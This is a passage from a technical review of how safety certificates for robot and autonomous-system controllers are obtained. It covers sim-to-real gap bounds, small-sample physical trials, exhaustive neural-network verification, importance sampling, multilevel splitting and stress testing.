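The published figures are so small because Akella and Ames treat every step as a separate sample, so 100 runs of 100 steps give N = 10,000. But steps within a run are not independent, and the share of bad steps can be much smaller than the share of bad runs. If 14 of the 100 runs each contain one bad step, only 0.14% of the steps are bad.

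This hardly matters for the simulator, because Akella and Ames simulated another 50,000 runs and estimated a violation probability of about zero. If none of those runs failed, the violation probability is below 0.03% at the same confidence, so the simulator's certificate was almost certainly true.

On the hardware, the robots broke the spacing limit in one of 100 runs. Akella and Ames then ran 400 more and found no step with a ratio below −3.057, but some of those runs may still have broken the limit. For example, a step from 1 cm inside the limit to 1 cm beyond it has a ratio of −1, so it would not have counted. Only the first 100 runs can therefore be used to bound the hardware's failure rate, which is at most about 6.5% with 99% confidence. If the real robots failed as rarely as the simulated ones, the chance of seeing a failure in 100 runs would be less than 3%. The real robots' failure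 rate is probably higher, but one failure is too few to estimate by how much.

The quadruped's certificate comes entirely from physical runs, which is rare. The 50 runs took 12.5 minutes in total and support a violation level of 8.8% at 99% confidence. Certifying the published 0.19% at the published confidence would take about 7,300 runs without a failure, or 30 hours of walking.

### How a true certificate fails on the machine

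Nothing was wrong with the simulator's certificate as a statement about the simulator. Take one scenario and run it in both places. Delays, wheel slip and errors in the measured positions change the trajectory, so the real run has a different robustness. It fails if it loses more than the margin that the simulated run had. For any Δ,

Pr[ ρ_real < 0 ] ≤ Pr[ ρ_sim < Δ ] + Pr[ ρ_sim − ρ_real > Δ ]

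A pass/fail certificate bounds Pr[ρ_sim < 0] but does not measure how many runs passed by a small margin. Such runs can be common with a collision filter, because the filter typically lets the robots drive freely until they are close to the minimum spacing and then lets them move along that limit. Suppose that 10% of simulated runs come within 1 cm of the limit without crossing it, and that in 10% of runs the margin is more than 1 cm smaller on hardware than in simulation. If the two are independent, at least 1% of real runs violate the minimum spacing, even if no simulated run does. Akella and Ames do not trace the cause of their failed run, so this is only one plausible explanation.

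More simulation and a controller that stays well away from unsafe states can make the first term on the right small, but the second term can only be estimated from tests on the physical robot.

### Subtracting the gap from the margin

One approach is to measure the loss and take it off the simulated margin. It predates the Robotarium test. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, proved that

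ρ* ≥ ρ̂ − e

Here ρ* is the robot's average robustness under the worst test condition, ρ̂ is the same quantity in the simulator, and e is the largest average difference between real and simulated robustness under any one condition. In the robot's worst condition, the simulated average is at least ρ̂ and the real average is at most e below the simulated one, so ρ* ≥ ρ̂ − e.

Cleaveland and colleagues subtract the distance between two whole trajectories. Comparing the scores instead is less conservative, because a difference that doesn't affect the specification isn't subtracted.

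Akella and colleagues choose their tests by Bayesian optimisation rather than at random. The method fits a smooth statistical model to the results so far and picks the next test where a bad result still looks plausible. It stops when the remaining uncertainty falls below a set tolerance. The resulting bound holds with a probability of about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶, but only if the engineer has set a correct limit in advance on how sharply robustness can vary between conditions. The bound is on average robustness under the worst condition, whereas a probabilistic certificate usually bounds the share of runs that fail.

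The robot was a Unitree A1 quadruped with a conventional trotting controller. The tests varied the commanded speed from 0.2 m/s backwards to 0.3 m/s forwards. The robot had to avoid overshooting that speed by more than a set amount in the first half-second, and stay close to it for the next second. In the simulator, the lowest average robustness was 0.014, so the simulated robot met the specification by a small margin. The table gives the result of the subtraction in the easiest and hardest of the four environments. The results for grass and sand lay in between.

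| Environment | Gap e | Lower bound on real robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory floor | 0.105 | 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091 |
| Stone ramp of about 4 degrees | 0.127 | 0.014 − 0.127 = −0.113 |

Neither bound is positive, so the method does not certify that the robot meets its specification. The robot did violate it in the laboratory, where the worst run had a robustness of −0.0454, still above the bound. Akella and colleagues think the battery was losing voltage, so the motors could no longer reach the highest speed. In the other environments, the robot slipped.

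Both tolerances in this specification enter the robustness directly, so widening each by 0.091 m/s raises every score by 0.091 and leaves the gap unchanged. A negative bound therefore still gives a guarantee, on average, if the robot is allowed to miss its speed by an extra 0.09 m/s, which is a lot for a machine that walks at 0.3 m/s at most.

Part of the gap may come from noise rather than simulator error. The gap is the average absolute difference in robustness between a real run and an independent simulated run. If robustness varies from run to run, this average is positive even when the simulator is perfect.

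### Adding the gap to the simulator

A robustness gap applies only to one controller and one specification, so a new policy needs new hardware runs. Later in 2022, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, instead measured the model's single-step error, which they could reuse while developing a controller. They sent a robot to a random point, gave it a random command, and recorded how far its next state was from the model's prediction. The largest of these errors, Λ, is a scenario bound on the error of a step sampled in this way.

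On the Robotarium, 600 measured steps gave a bound of Λ = 0.198 that holds for 99.5% of steps with 95% confidence. Another 1,800 measurements were consistent with this bound. On the quadruped, 100 measured steps were enough for a bound that holds for 97% of steps at the same confidence.

Next, they changed the simulator so that every step ends at the model's prediction plus a random disturbance d, drawn uniformly from all vectors no longer than Λ. They then tested conventional controllers there with random obstacles and goals, until they found one for each robot that, with 95% confidence, succeeds in at least 99% of runs. They tried at least ten sets of controllers, and with ten attempts at a 95% test, the chance of at least one false pass can be as high as 40%. A further 20,000 simulated runs of the chosen controllers supported the result, so it was probably not a false pass. On hardware,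 the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the quadruped.

The 99% figure isn't proven to carry over to the physical robot, for two reasons. First, Λ covers 99.5% of steps, and a run can last 200 steps. If the errors were independent, about 63% of 200-step runs would contain at least one error above Λ. Second, a real robot with a dragging wheel makes the same error at every step, which random disturbances don't reproduce. Krasowski and colleagues had the same problem. Akella and colleagues prove that the set of states the noisy model can reach in one step contains the real next state with high probability. Part of that guarantee would apply to a controller that stayed safe for every disturbance in the set, but their test only samples the disturbances.

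The number 0.198 is also hard to interpret, because the error combines position in metres and heading in radians. A robot limited to 0.2 m/s moves less than 7 mm in one step of 0.033 seconds, so almost all of the error is probably in the heading. The disturbance formula, as written, could move the robot by up to 20 cm in a step, about 30 times as far as its wheels could move it back. No controller could correct for that, so the simulation probably used a smaller disturbance.

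The physical runs are the best evidence about the robots. Taken alone, 40 successes in 40 runs give a 99% confidence upper bound of 10.9% on the failure rate, and 10 successes in 10 runs give a bound of 36.9%.

A constant gap that covers a robot's fastest motions can also be too pessimistic for slow ones. On the KUKA arm, for example, the error grew with the commanded acceleration. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) compare a simple model with a detailed, random simulator that stands in for the robot. They estimate a gap γ(x, u) that depends on the state and the command, and that bounds the distance between the simulator's average next state and the model's prediction. To show why randomness matters, they took a controller designed for a simulator without it and ran it 1,000 times from one starting position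 of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of those runs.

The method finds γ by averaging repeated simulator runs at many sampled states, fitting a smooth function that lies above the observed differences, and adding allowances for the states between samples and for the noise in the averages. The proof bounds the chance of a bad average at each sampled state separately, which does not justify its conclusion that all the averages are good at once. Guaranteeing that with the union bound requires a smaller error probability at each state, and so many more simulator runs. The inequality also limits only the average next state, and a single step can land further away. The method's case studies ran in simulators, so the gap to a physical robot has not been measured.

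### What 50 physical trials can certify

Many manipulation tasks lack a reliable simulator. Robots learn to pour, fold or stack by imitating human demonstrations on real hardware, and researchers often report a success rate from fewer than 50 runs. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) gives performance bounds computed directly from such runs. Of the physical tests covered here, its tests come closest to a certificate for a neural policy on the robot itself.

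Vincent and colleagues tested a robot arm that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. A diffusion policy controls the arm. This is a neural network that starts from random commands and refines them step by step, using camera images. During training, the table held no other objects. The researchers ran the policy on the physical robot 50 times in each of two new settings. With other objects on the table but none of them red, 38 runs succeeded. With a second red object in view, only four did. With 95% confidence, the success rate is at least 64.1% in the first setting and at least 3.5% in the second.

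With 38 successes in 50 trials, the observed failure rate is 24%, but the certified violation level is 35.9% at δ = 5%. The table shows the Clopper-Pearson limits for other numbers of successes.

| Failures in 50 trials | Certified ε, with δ = 5% | Certified ε, with δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 24.2% |
| 12 | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Fifty trials can show that a policy succeeds more than half the time, or that it meets a required success rate such as the 60% that Vincent and colleagues use as an example. They are too few to bound the failure probability near 1%. A 1% bound takes 299 trials without a failure even at δ = 5%, and the engineer has to reset the scene by hand before each one.

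Vincent and colleagues also bound the whole distribution of a continuous score, such as a reward, but this doesn't help much with only 50 trials. At 95% confidence, the standard version of this bound adds about 17 percentage points to the observed share of runs below any given score, so it gives no information about the worst 17% of runs, which matter most for safety. Their version is slightly tighter.

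For pass/fail tests, adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes gives a tighter limit than Clopper-Pearson. Because counts are whole numbers, the Clopper-Pearson limit usually has more confidence than the engineer asked for, and the random number removes the excess. As a result, two engineers who both see 38 successes can report different limits, between 64% and 66%. For four successes, the range is 2.8% to 4.0%. The engineer must draw the number only once, because redrawing until the limit looks good would invalidate the confidence.

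Independence is also harder to achieve in physical trials. A simulator can reset exactly, but in a laboratory the light changes towards sunset, parts wear and batteries drain, as the quadruped's did. Vincent and colleagues recommend fixing the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions before the first run. They warn in particular against continuing until enough runs have succeeded.

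Experimenters are more tempted to stop early or carry on when each trial takes minutes of someone's time. Dividing δ among several looks at the results keeps the bound valid, but loosens it noticeably with so few trials. With an overall δ of 5% and three planned looks, 50 trials without a failure bound the failure probability at 7.9% instead of 5.8%. For tests with no fixed schedule, Vincent and colleagues point to confidence sequences, bounds that hold at every sample size at once.

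The result also applies only to the setting in which the trials took place. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues changed colours in five manipulation tasks. A lime green can and a beige floor badly hurt a policy that picks up cans, while a blue cube made little difference to a policy that lifts cubes. They see no clear reason for this, so testing in the new setting is safer than guessing. They also used simulation to check the method. For each task, they computed 100 bounds from 40 runs each, and between 90 and 97 of the bounds held, against a target of 95.

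The same limits can be used to compare two policies. Vincent and colleagues used published physical trials to compute a lower limit on the success rate of RT-2, a large robot policy, and an upper limit on that of another policy, VC-1, each with 97.5% confidence. In all three test settings, RT-2's lower limit was above VC-1's upper limit. Each comparison holds with 95% confidence, and all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.

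A simulator can tighten the bound obtained from a given number of physical trials, but only if it predicts which runs will fail. The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the probability that a run passes in simulation and fails on the machine. Suppose the ice-pouring policy also failed in 24% of simulated runs, measured over so many runs that the error is negligible. The engineer repeats 50 of the simulated scenarios on the real arm and finds none that passed in simulation and failed in reality. The probability of such a disagreement is then at most 5.8% with 95% confidence, so the real failure rate is at most 29.8%, compared with 36.0% from the physical trials alone. With two disagreements, the bound rises to 36.1%, which is no better than the bound from physical trials alone. The simulator also gives no advantage for a policy that almost never fails in simulation,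 since 50 paired runs without a disagreement give the same 5.8% bound as 50 physical trials without a failure.

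## Comparison with exhaustive verification and with searches for rare failures

A sampled certificate allows failing scenarios with total probability up to ε, however many rollouts an engineer runs. Exhaustive verification rules out failures in a given region because its bound holds for every state there. Researchers have done this for neural controllers in closed loop only on small systems.

### Every starting state of an aircraft encounter

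*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* analyses networks loosely modelled on the family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Once a second, a network issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". Each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons and takes four inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are within 500 ft of each other horizontally. A near collision occurs if they are also within 100 ft vertically when that time runs out.

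In the encounter model, the intruder accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, with equal probability. The aircraft with the network responds to each advisory a second late, and 20% of the time it accelerates the wrong way.

The method divides the four inputs into box-shaped cells. For each cell, a network verification tool finds every advisory that the network could issue anywhere inside it. A program then works backwards from the near collisions and computes a bound P(c) for each cell c:

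P(c) = max over advisories possible in c of Σ (over outcomes i) pᵢ × max over cells c′ that outcome i can reach of P(c′)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, one combination of the two aircraft's accelerations. The outer maximum takes the worst advisory in the cell, and the inner one takes the worst cell the aircraft could reach. P(c) is therefore at least as high as the true probability from any state in c. The overestimate grows over the 40 steps unless the program splits the cells where it matters most. The table gives the bounds for a simplified problem in which the intruder starts every step descending at 90 ft/s.

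| Splitting rule | Cells | Time on 5 cores | Bound on near collisions, 40 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only where advisories differ, before the backward pass | 340,000 | 157 s | 100% |
| Also split where P varies by over 0.5 among the next cells | 690,000 | 218 s | 100% |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 37.2% |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 3.05% |
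| Also split where the choice of advisory changes P by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 2.68% |

The network and the aircraft are the same in every row, so the drop from 100% to 2.68% comes entirely from the analysis. The full problem took about ten days on nine cores. The bound is 6.05% for the worst starting state and 4.73% when both aircraft start in level flight. Probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated encounters at each of various starting points were high in the same places as the bound, but over a slightly smaller region.

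Both approaches yield a percentage, but a sampled certificate bounds the average over random encounters, whereas the 6.05% bound holds from each starting state separately and needs no δ. Sampling could not easily match that bound. The cell where it occurs is about 8 ft high and spans 0.8 ft/s in each vertical speed. If all the cells at 40 seconds were that small, there would be about 134 million for each previous advisory. At an overall δ of 10⁻⁶, sampling would need 522 encounters in each cell, all without a near collision, or about 70 billion for each previous advisory. It would still bound only the average within each cell.

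If someone else can choose the starting state, the exhaustive bound still holds but the sampled one does not. Neither bound covers an intruder that tries to collide, because the model lets the intruder accelerate only at random. Other reachability analyses allow any acceleration within a range, but they only classify the system as safe or unsafe. According to the study, they would classify it as unsafe even if the probability of reaching an unsafe state were extremely low.

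### A specification turned into a network

Exhaustive methods can also handle signal temporal logic. Hashemi and Hoxha, whose quadrotor flew through three hoops, worked on this earlier. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, convert an STL formula into a neural network. This is possible because robustness consists of minimums and maximums, and a network can compute both exactly with the common ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

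max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If the physics model is also a ReLU network, the engineer can chain copies of the controller and the physics model, one pair per time step, and attach the formula at the end. This produces one large network that takes a starting state and returns the robustness. The closed loop meets the specification from every starting state if the network's lowest possible output is positive, a condition that network verification tools are designed to check.

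The difficulty is the size of the chain. With three layers per step for the controller and three for the physics, a 500-step quadrotor flight needs 3,000 layers, plus those for the formula.

For networks with other activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, which limits how far apart two results can be per unit of distance between their inputs. They describe this approach as sound and complete, meaning it never approves a system that breaks the specification and never rejects one that meets it.

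A constant of this kind lets a finite number of rollouts cover a continuous set. Suppose robustness changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between starting states, and every simulated start has a robustness of at least 0.1. Then every start within 0.1 of a simulated one also passes. A regular grid needs 64 starts to cover a square with sides of 1, and about 10¹⁵ to cover a twelve-dimensional cube with the same sides, even without gusts. A zero-failure test needs 1,375 rollouts in either case, but certifies only 99% of the square or cube.

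### 1,400 samples against a formal tool

*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) combines random sampling with a Lipschitz constant. The method draws starting states, simulates each one, takes the smallest convex shape that contains all the end states, and pads it by a fixed distance. Under the theorem's assumptions, and with a chosen confidence, the padded shape contains every state the system can reach, with no exception for a set of size ε.

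Their test system was linear, with two state variables and a controller with two layers of five neurons each. They state that 1,400 samples from the edge of the starting set are enough for 99.99% confidence when the padding is 0.02 and the Lipschitz constant is 1.

A short argument gives nearly the same number. Suppose the starting set is a square with sides of 0.5. Its perimeter is 2, which we can divide into 100 stretches of length 0.02. If every stretch contains a sample, each state on the edge is within 0.02 of a simulated one, and its end state falls within the padding. The probability that M samples all miss a given stretch is 0.99^M, so the probability that at least one stretch is empty is at most 100 × 0.99^M. This bound equals 10⁻⁴ when M is about 1,375.

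This is also the size of the zero-failure test for ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶, because the union bound divides 10⁻⁴ among 100 stretches, leaving 10⁻⁶ for each. For the same number of rollouts, the engineer gains a claim about all states instead of 99% of them, but needs a proven Lipschitz constant and must assume that the edge of the reachable set comes from the edge of the starting set.

Lew and colleagues compared their method, using 1,000 samples, with ReachLP, a formal tool that bounds the output of every layer of the network. Sampling was significantly faster and gave a tighter set. ReachLP's sets always contain every reachable state, but making them tight requires splitting the starting set, here into 16 pieces, which takes much longer. Both methods were accurate over five steps, but over nine steps ReachLP became much looser, even with ten neurons.

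The advantage depends on the system being small and smooth. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, the same argument requires about 16,100 samples. In a twelve-dimensional cube with sides of 0.5, it requires more than 10²¹. The binomial test avoids this growth only because it allows failures with probability up to ε.

### Faster controllers and camera images

Exhaustive verification becomes harder when a controller issues commands more often, even though control engineers usually expect this to improve performance. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, using two state variables, the distance from the centre line and the heading error. They divided the state space into 16,384 cells and could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway when it starts from 90% of them with one command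 per second, 89% with two, 76% with ten and 0% with a hundred.

The fall to zero is an artifact of dividing the aircraft's positions into cells. At 5 m/s, the aircraft moves at most 5 cm between commands at 100 Hz. If the cells span the 22 m of positions in the network's training images, each is about 17 cm wide. The analysis records only which cell the aircraft is in, so it cannot rule out that an aircraft that has just entered a cell is already at the far side and about to enter the next one. The aircraft can therefore appear to drift a whole cell at every step. A sampled test needs no more rollouts at 100 Hz than at 1 Hz.

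To avoid the problem, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error allowance, and let the aircraft steer continuously. This verified 84% of the cells, but the proof is valid only if the allowance covers the network's true output throughout the cell. Network verification tools could not determine whether it did for around 80% of the cells, even when one tool had 12 hours. They confirmed most of the others but found a few where the true error exceeded the allowance by about 5%. Widening all the allowances by 10% lowered the verified share only to 83%, but the tools did little better when the check was repeated, so most of that share remains unproven.

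The aircraft also steers by camera, so checking every input would mean checking every image that looks like a runway, and nobody can write down that set. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to draw the 8 × 16 pixel image that the controller would receive in a given aircraft state. Two further inputs control details such as the visibility of the dashes on the centre line. The combined network has four inputs instead of the controller's 128, few enough to divide into cells.

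The resulting guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 simulator images from a 200 m stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues also measure how far each training image is from the nearest image that the generator can produce, but a small distance doesn't show that the generator can reproduce skid marks or lighting that are missing from the training data. An exhaustive proof may therefore not hold for the real machine, just as some certificates computed in simulation failed on physical robots.

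Exhaustive verification is also limited by dimension. A grid with 128 divisions per variable has 16,384 cells for the taxiing aircraft and about 2 × 10²⁵ for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. Adaptive splitting greatly reduces the number of cells, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially with dimension. In 2026, Curcio and colleagues certified the enlarged quadrotor region, which has twelve dimensions, using only a simulator.

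### What a small violation level costs

A violation level of 1% is high for a machine that runs all day. Over 100 independent episodes, a policy that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once. If the quadrotor's ten-second flights ran back to back for an hour, each starting afresh from the certified distribution, the chance would be 97%. Keeping the risk over 100 episodes below 1% requires ε = 10⁻⁴ per episode, which takes about 138,000 rollouts without a failure at δ = 10⁻⁶. By the union bound, the 1% limit holds even if the episodes are not independent.

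The 13.8 million clean rollouts needed for ε = 10⁻⁶ at the same δ would take 16 days on one core if each simulated flight took a tenth of a second to compute, which is feasible. The same test is much harder to run in a detailed driving simulator. In recent years, US roads have seen a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. Certifying a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles from one-mile rollouts requires ε = 10⁻⁸, and therefore 1.38 billion simulated miles without a fatal crash. At 30 mph, that is over 5,000 years of driving, so the simulator would have to run thousands of times faster than real time to finish within a year or so.

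### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the test and corrects for this afterwards. The engineer draws scenarios from a proposal distribution q, which favours dangerous ones, and multiplies each result by the weight w = p/q, where p is the density of the original distribution D. If q draws strong gusts 50 times as often as D does, each failure in a strong gust counts as 1/50 of a failure. The average of the weighted results over all drawn scenarios is an unbiased estimate of the violation probability, provided that q can produce every failing scenario.

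The weighted results are no longer zeros and ones, so the binomial bounds don't apply. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement. They first search for a region of starting states where failures are common, then draw a fraction α of the test from that region and the rest from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), and with confidence 1 − δ

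V ≤ Z + √(2S ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1))

where Z is the average weighted result and S is its sample variance.

They tested this on a car braking behind another car and on a quadrotor with twelve state variables, with a conventional controller rather than a neural one. The quadrotor had to stay between two heights for five seconds. With a million rollouts and δ = 10⁻⁶, their bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the ordinary binomial test. The true rate was about 1.37%. Even with a perfect search for failing starts, their formula would give about 1.39% on average, and their search was imperfect, so the usual gain is probably smaller than this comparison suggests.

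For very rare failures, the formula doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed, because its last term remains even if every rollout passes. With α = 15% and δ = 10⁻⁶, reducing that term to 10⁻⁶ takes 39.8 million rollouts, nearly three times as many as the plain zero-failure test needs.

A better inequality could reduce that number, but not below 13.8 million. For any proposal fixed in advance, the ratio q/p averages at most 1 over the original distribution. If we collect the scenarios with the lowest ratios until their original probability adds up to ε, the proposal therefore draws from this set with probability at most ε. If all the failures lie there, N rollouts miss them with probability at least (1 − ε)^N, which is the risk in the plain test. Fewer rollouts suffice only if the engineer knows something that rules out failures in the scenarios the proposal undersamples.

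Exhaustive verification could reduce the number of rollouts that a probabilistic certificate needs. Suppose a proof shows that the policy is safe in a part of the operating region that accounts for 99% of the scenarios. The engineer can then sample only from the remaining 1%, where a violation level of 10⁻⁴ is enough for 10⁻⁶ overall. That takes 138,000 rollouts without a violation instead of 13.8 million.

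Importance sampling can still give a good estimate without such knowledge. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a network to choose the distribution of the next disturbance from the current state. In one example, an inverted pendulum under a rule-based controller, the network learned to push the pendulum in the direction it was already leaning. The resulting rollouts included falls to both sides, whereas all the ordinary rollouts in the comparison were safe. Over four test systems, the method's estimates were more accurate than those of ordinary sampling and earlier importance-sampling methods.

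The estimate has no finite-sample bound. A run's weight is the product of its step weights, so a weight of 1.05 at each of 500 steps gives about 4 × 10¹⁰. One such run can outweigh all the others, and a test that misses it will underestimate the probability. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a proposal places many samples in the gap between two separate groups of failures. Some methods also divide by the sum of the weights, and that estimate equals the true value only in the limit of infinitely many samples, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes.

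### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting, which is closely related to subset simulation, approaches the failure in stages. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) groups it with other methods that use intermediate levels to guide samples towards the rare event. With an STL specification, robustness can define the levels. The engineer runs 1,000 flights, keeps the 100 with the lowest robustness, and makes new flights from them by redrawing some of their gusts, accepting only those whose robustness stays below the current level. The engineer then keeps the worst tenth of these and repeats until flights begin to fail. If this takes six rounds, each with a probability of one in ten, the estimated failure probability is 10⁻⁶.

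If the flights in each round were independent, 6,000 rollouts would give an estimate with a typical error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million rollouts for the same accuracy, and 6,000 would include no failures more than 99% of the time.

The flights are not independent, though, since each descends from an earlier one, and the levels depend on the results. The exact binomial bound therefore no longer applies, and the usual error estimates are approximations that improve as the number of flights grows. A more serious risk for neural policies is that a failure may come without warning. If the network returns an extreme command in a small patch of states far from any obstacle, flights near that patch have high robustness and the procedure discards them in the first round. It then estimates the probability of a different failure, and the reported error can be small even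 though the estimate leaves out the failure in that patch.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures but does not estimate the probability of failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method as a reinforcement learning agent that chooses the disturbances at each step and earns a reward for causing a failure along a likely trajectory. An early application tested a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system by searching for the most likely trajectories that end in a mid-air collision.

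The search gives an engineer a concrete failure to repair or to add to the training scenarios. But it tends to converge on a single failure, as Delecki and colleagues point out, and the likelihood of one trajectory doesn't show how many others also fail. A thousand gust sequences, each less likely than the one the agent found, can together account for most of the violation probability. If the search finds nothing, the policy may be safe or the agent may have learned poorly, and the search provides no δ to distinguish the two.

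A policy that survives the worst disturbances a search can find may still fail under milder ones. Engineers who test conventional real-time systems often assume that a system that passes a critical test will also pass less critical ones, but according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), this generally does not hold for autonomous driving systems. An autopilot may handle a car that cuts in very close and then misjudge one that leaves more room, so engineers still have to sample ordinary cases.
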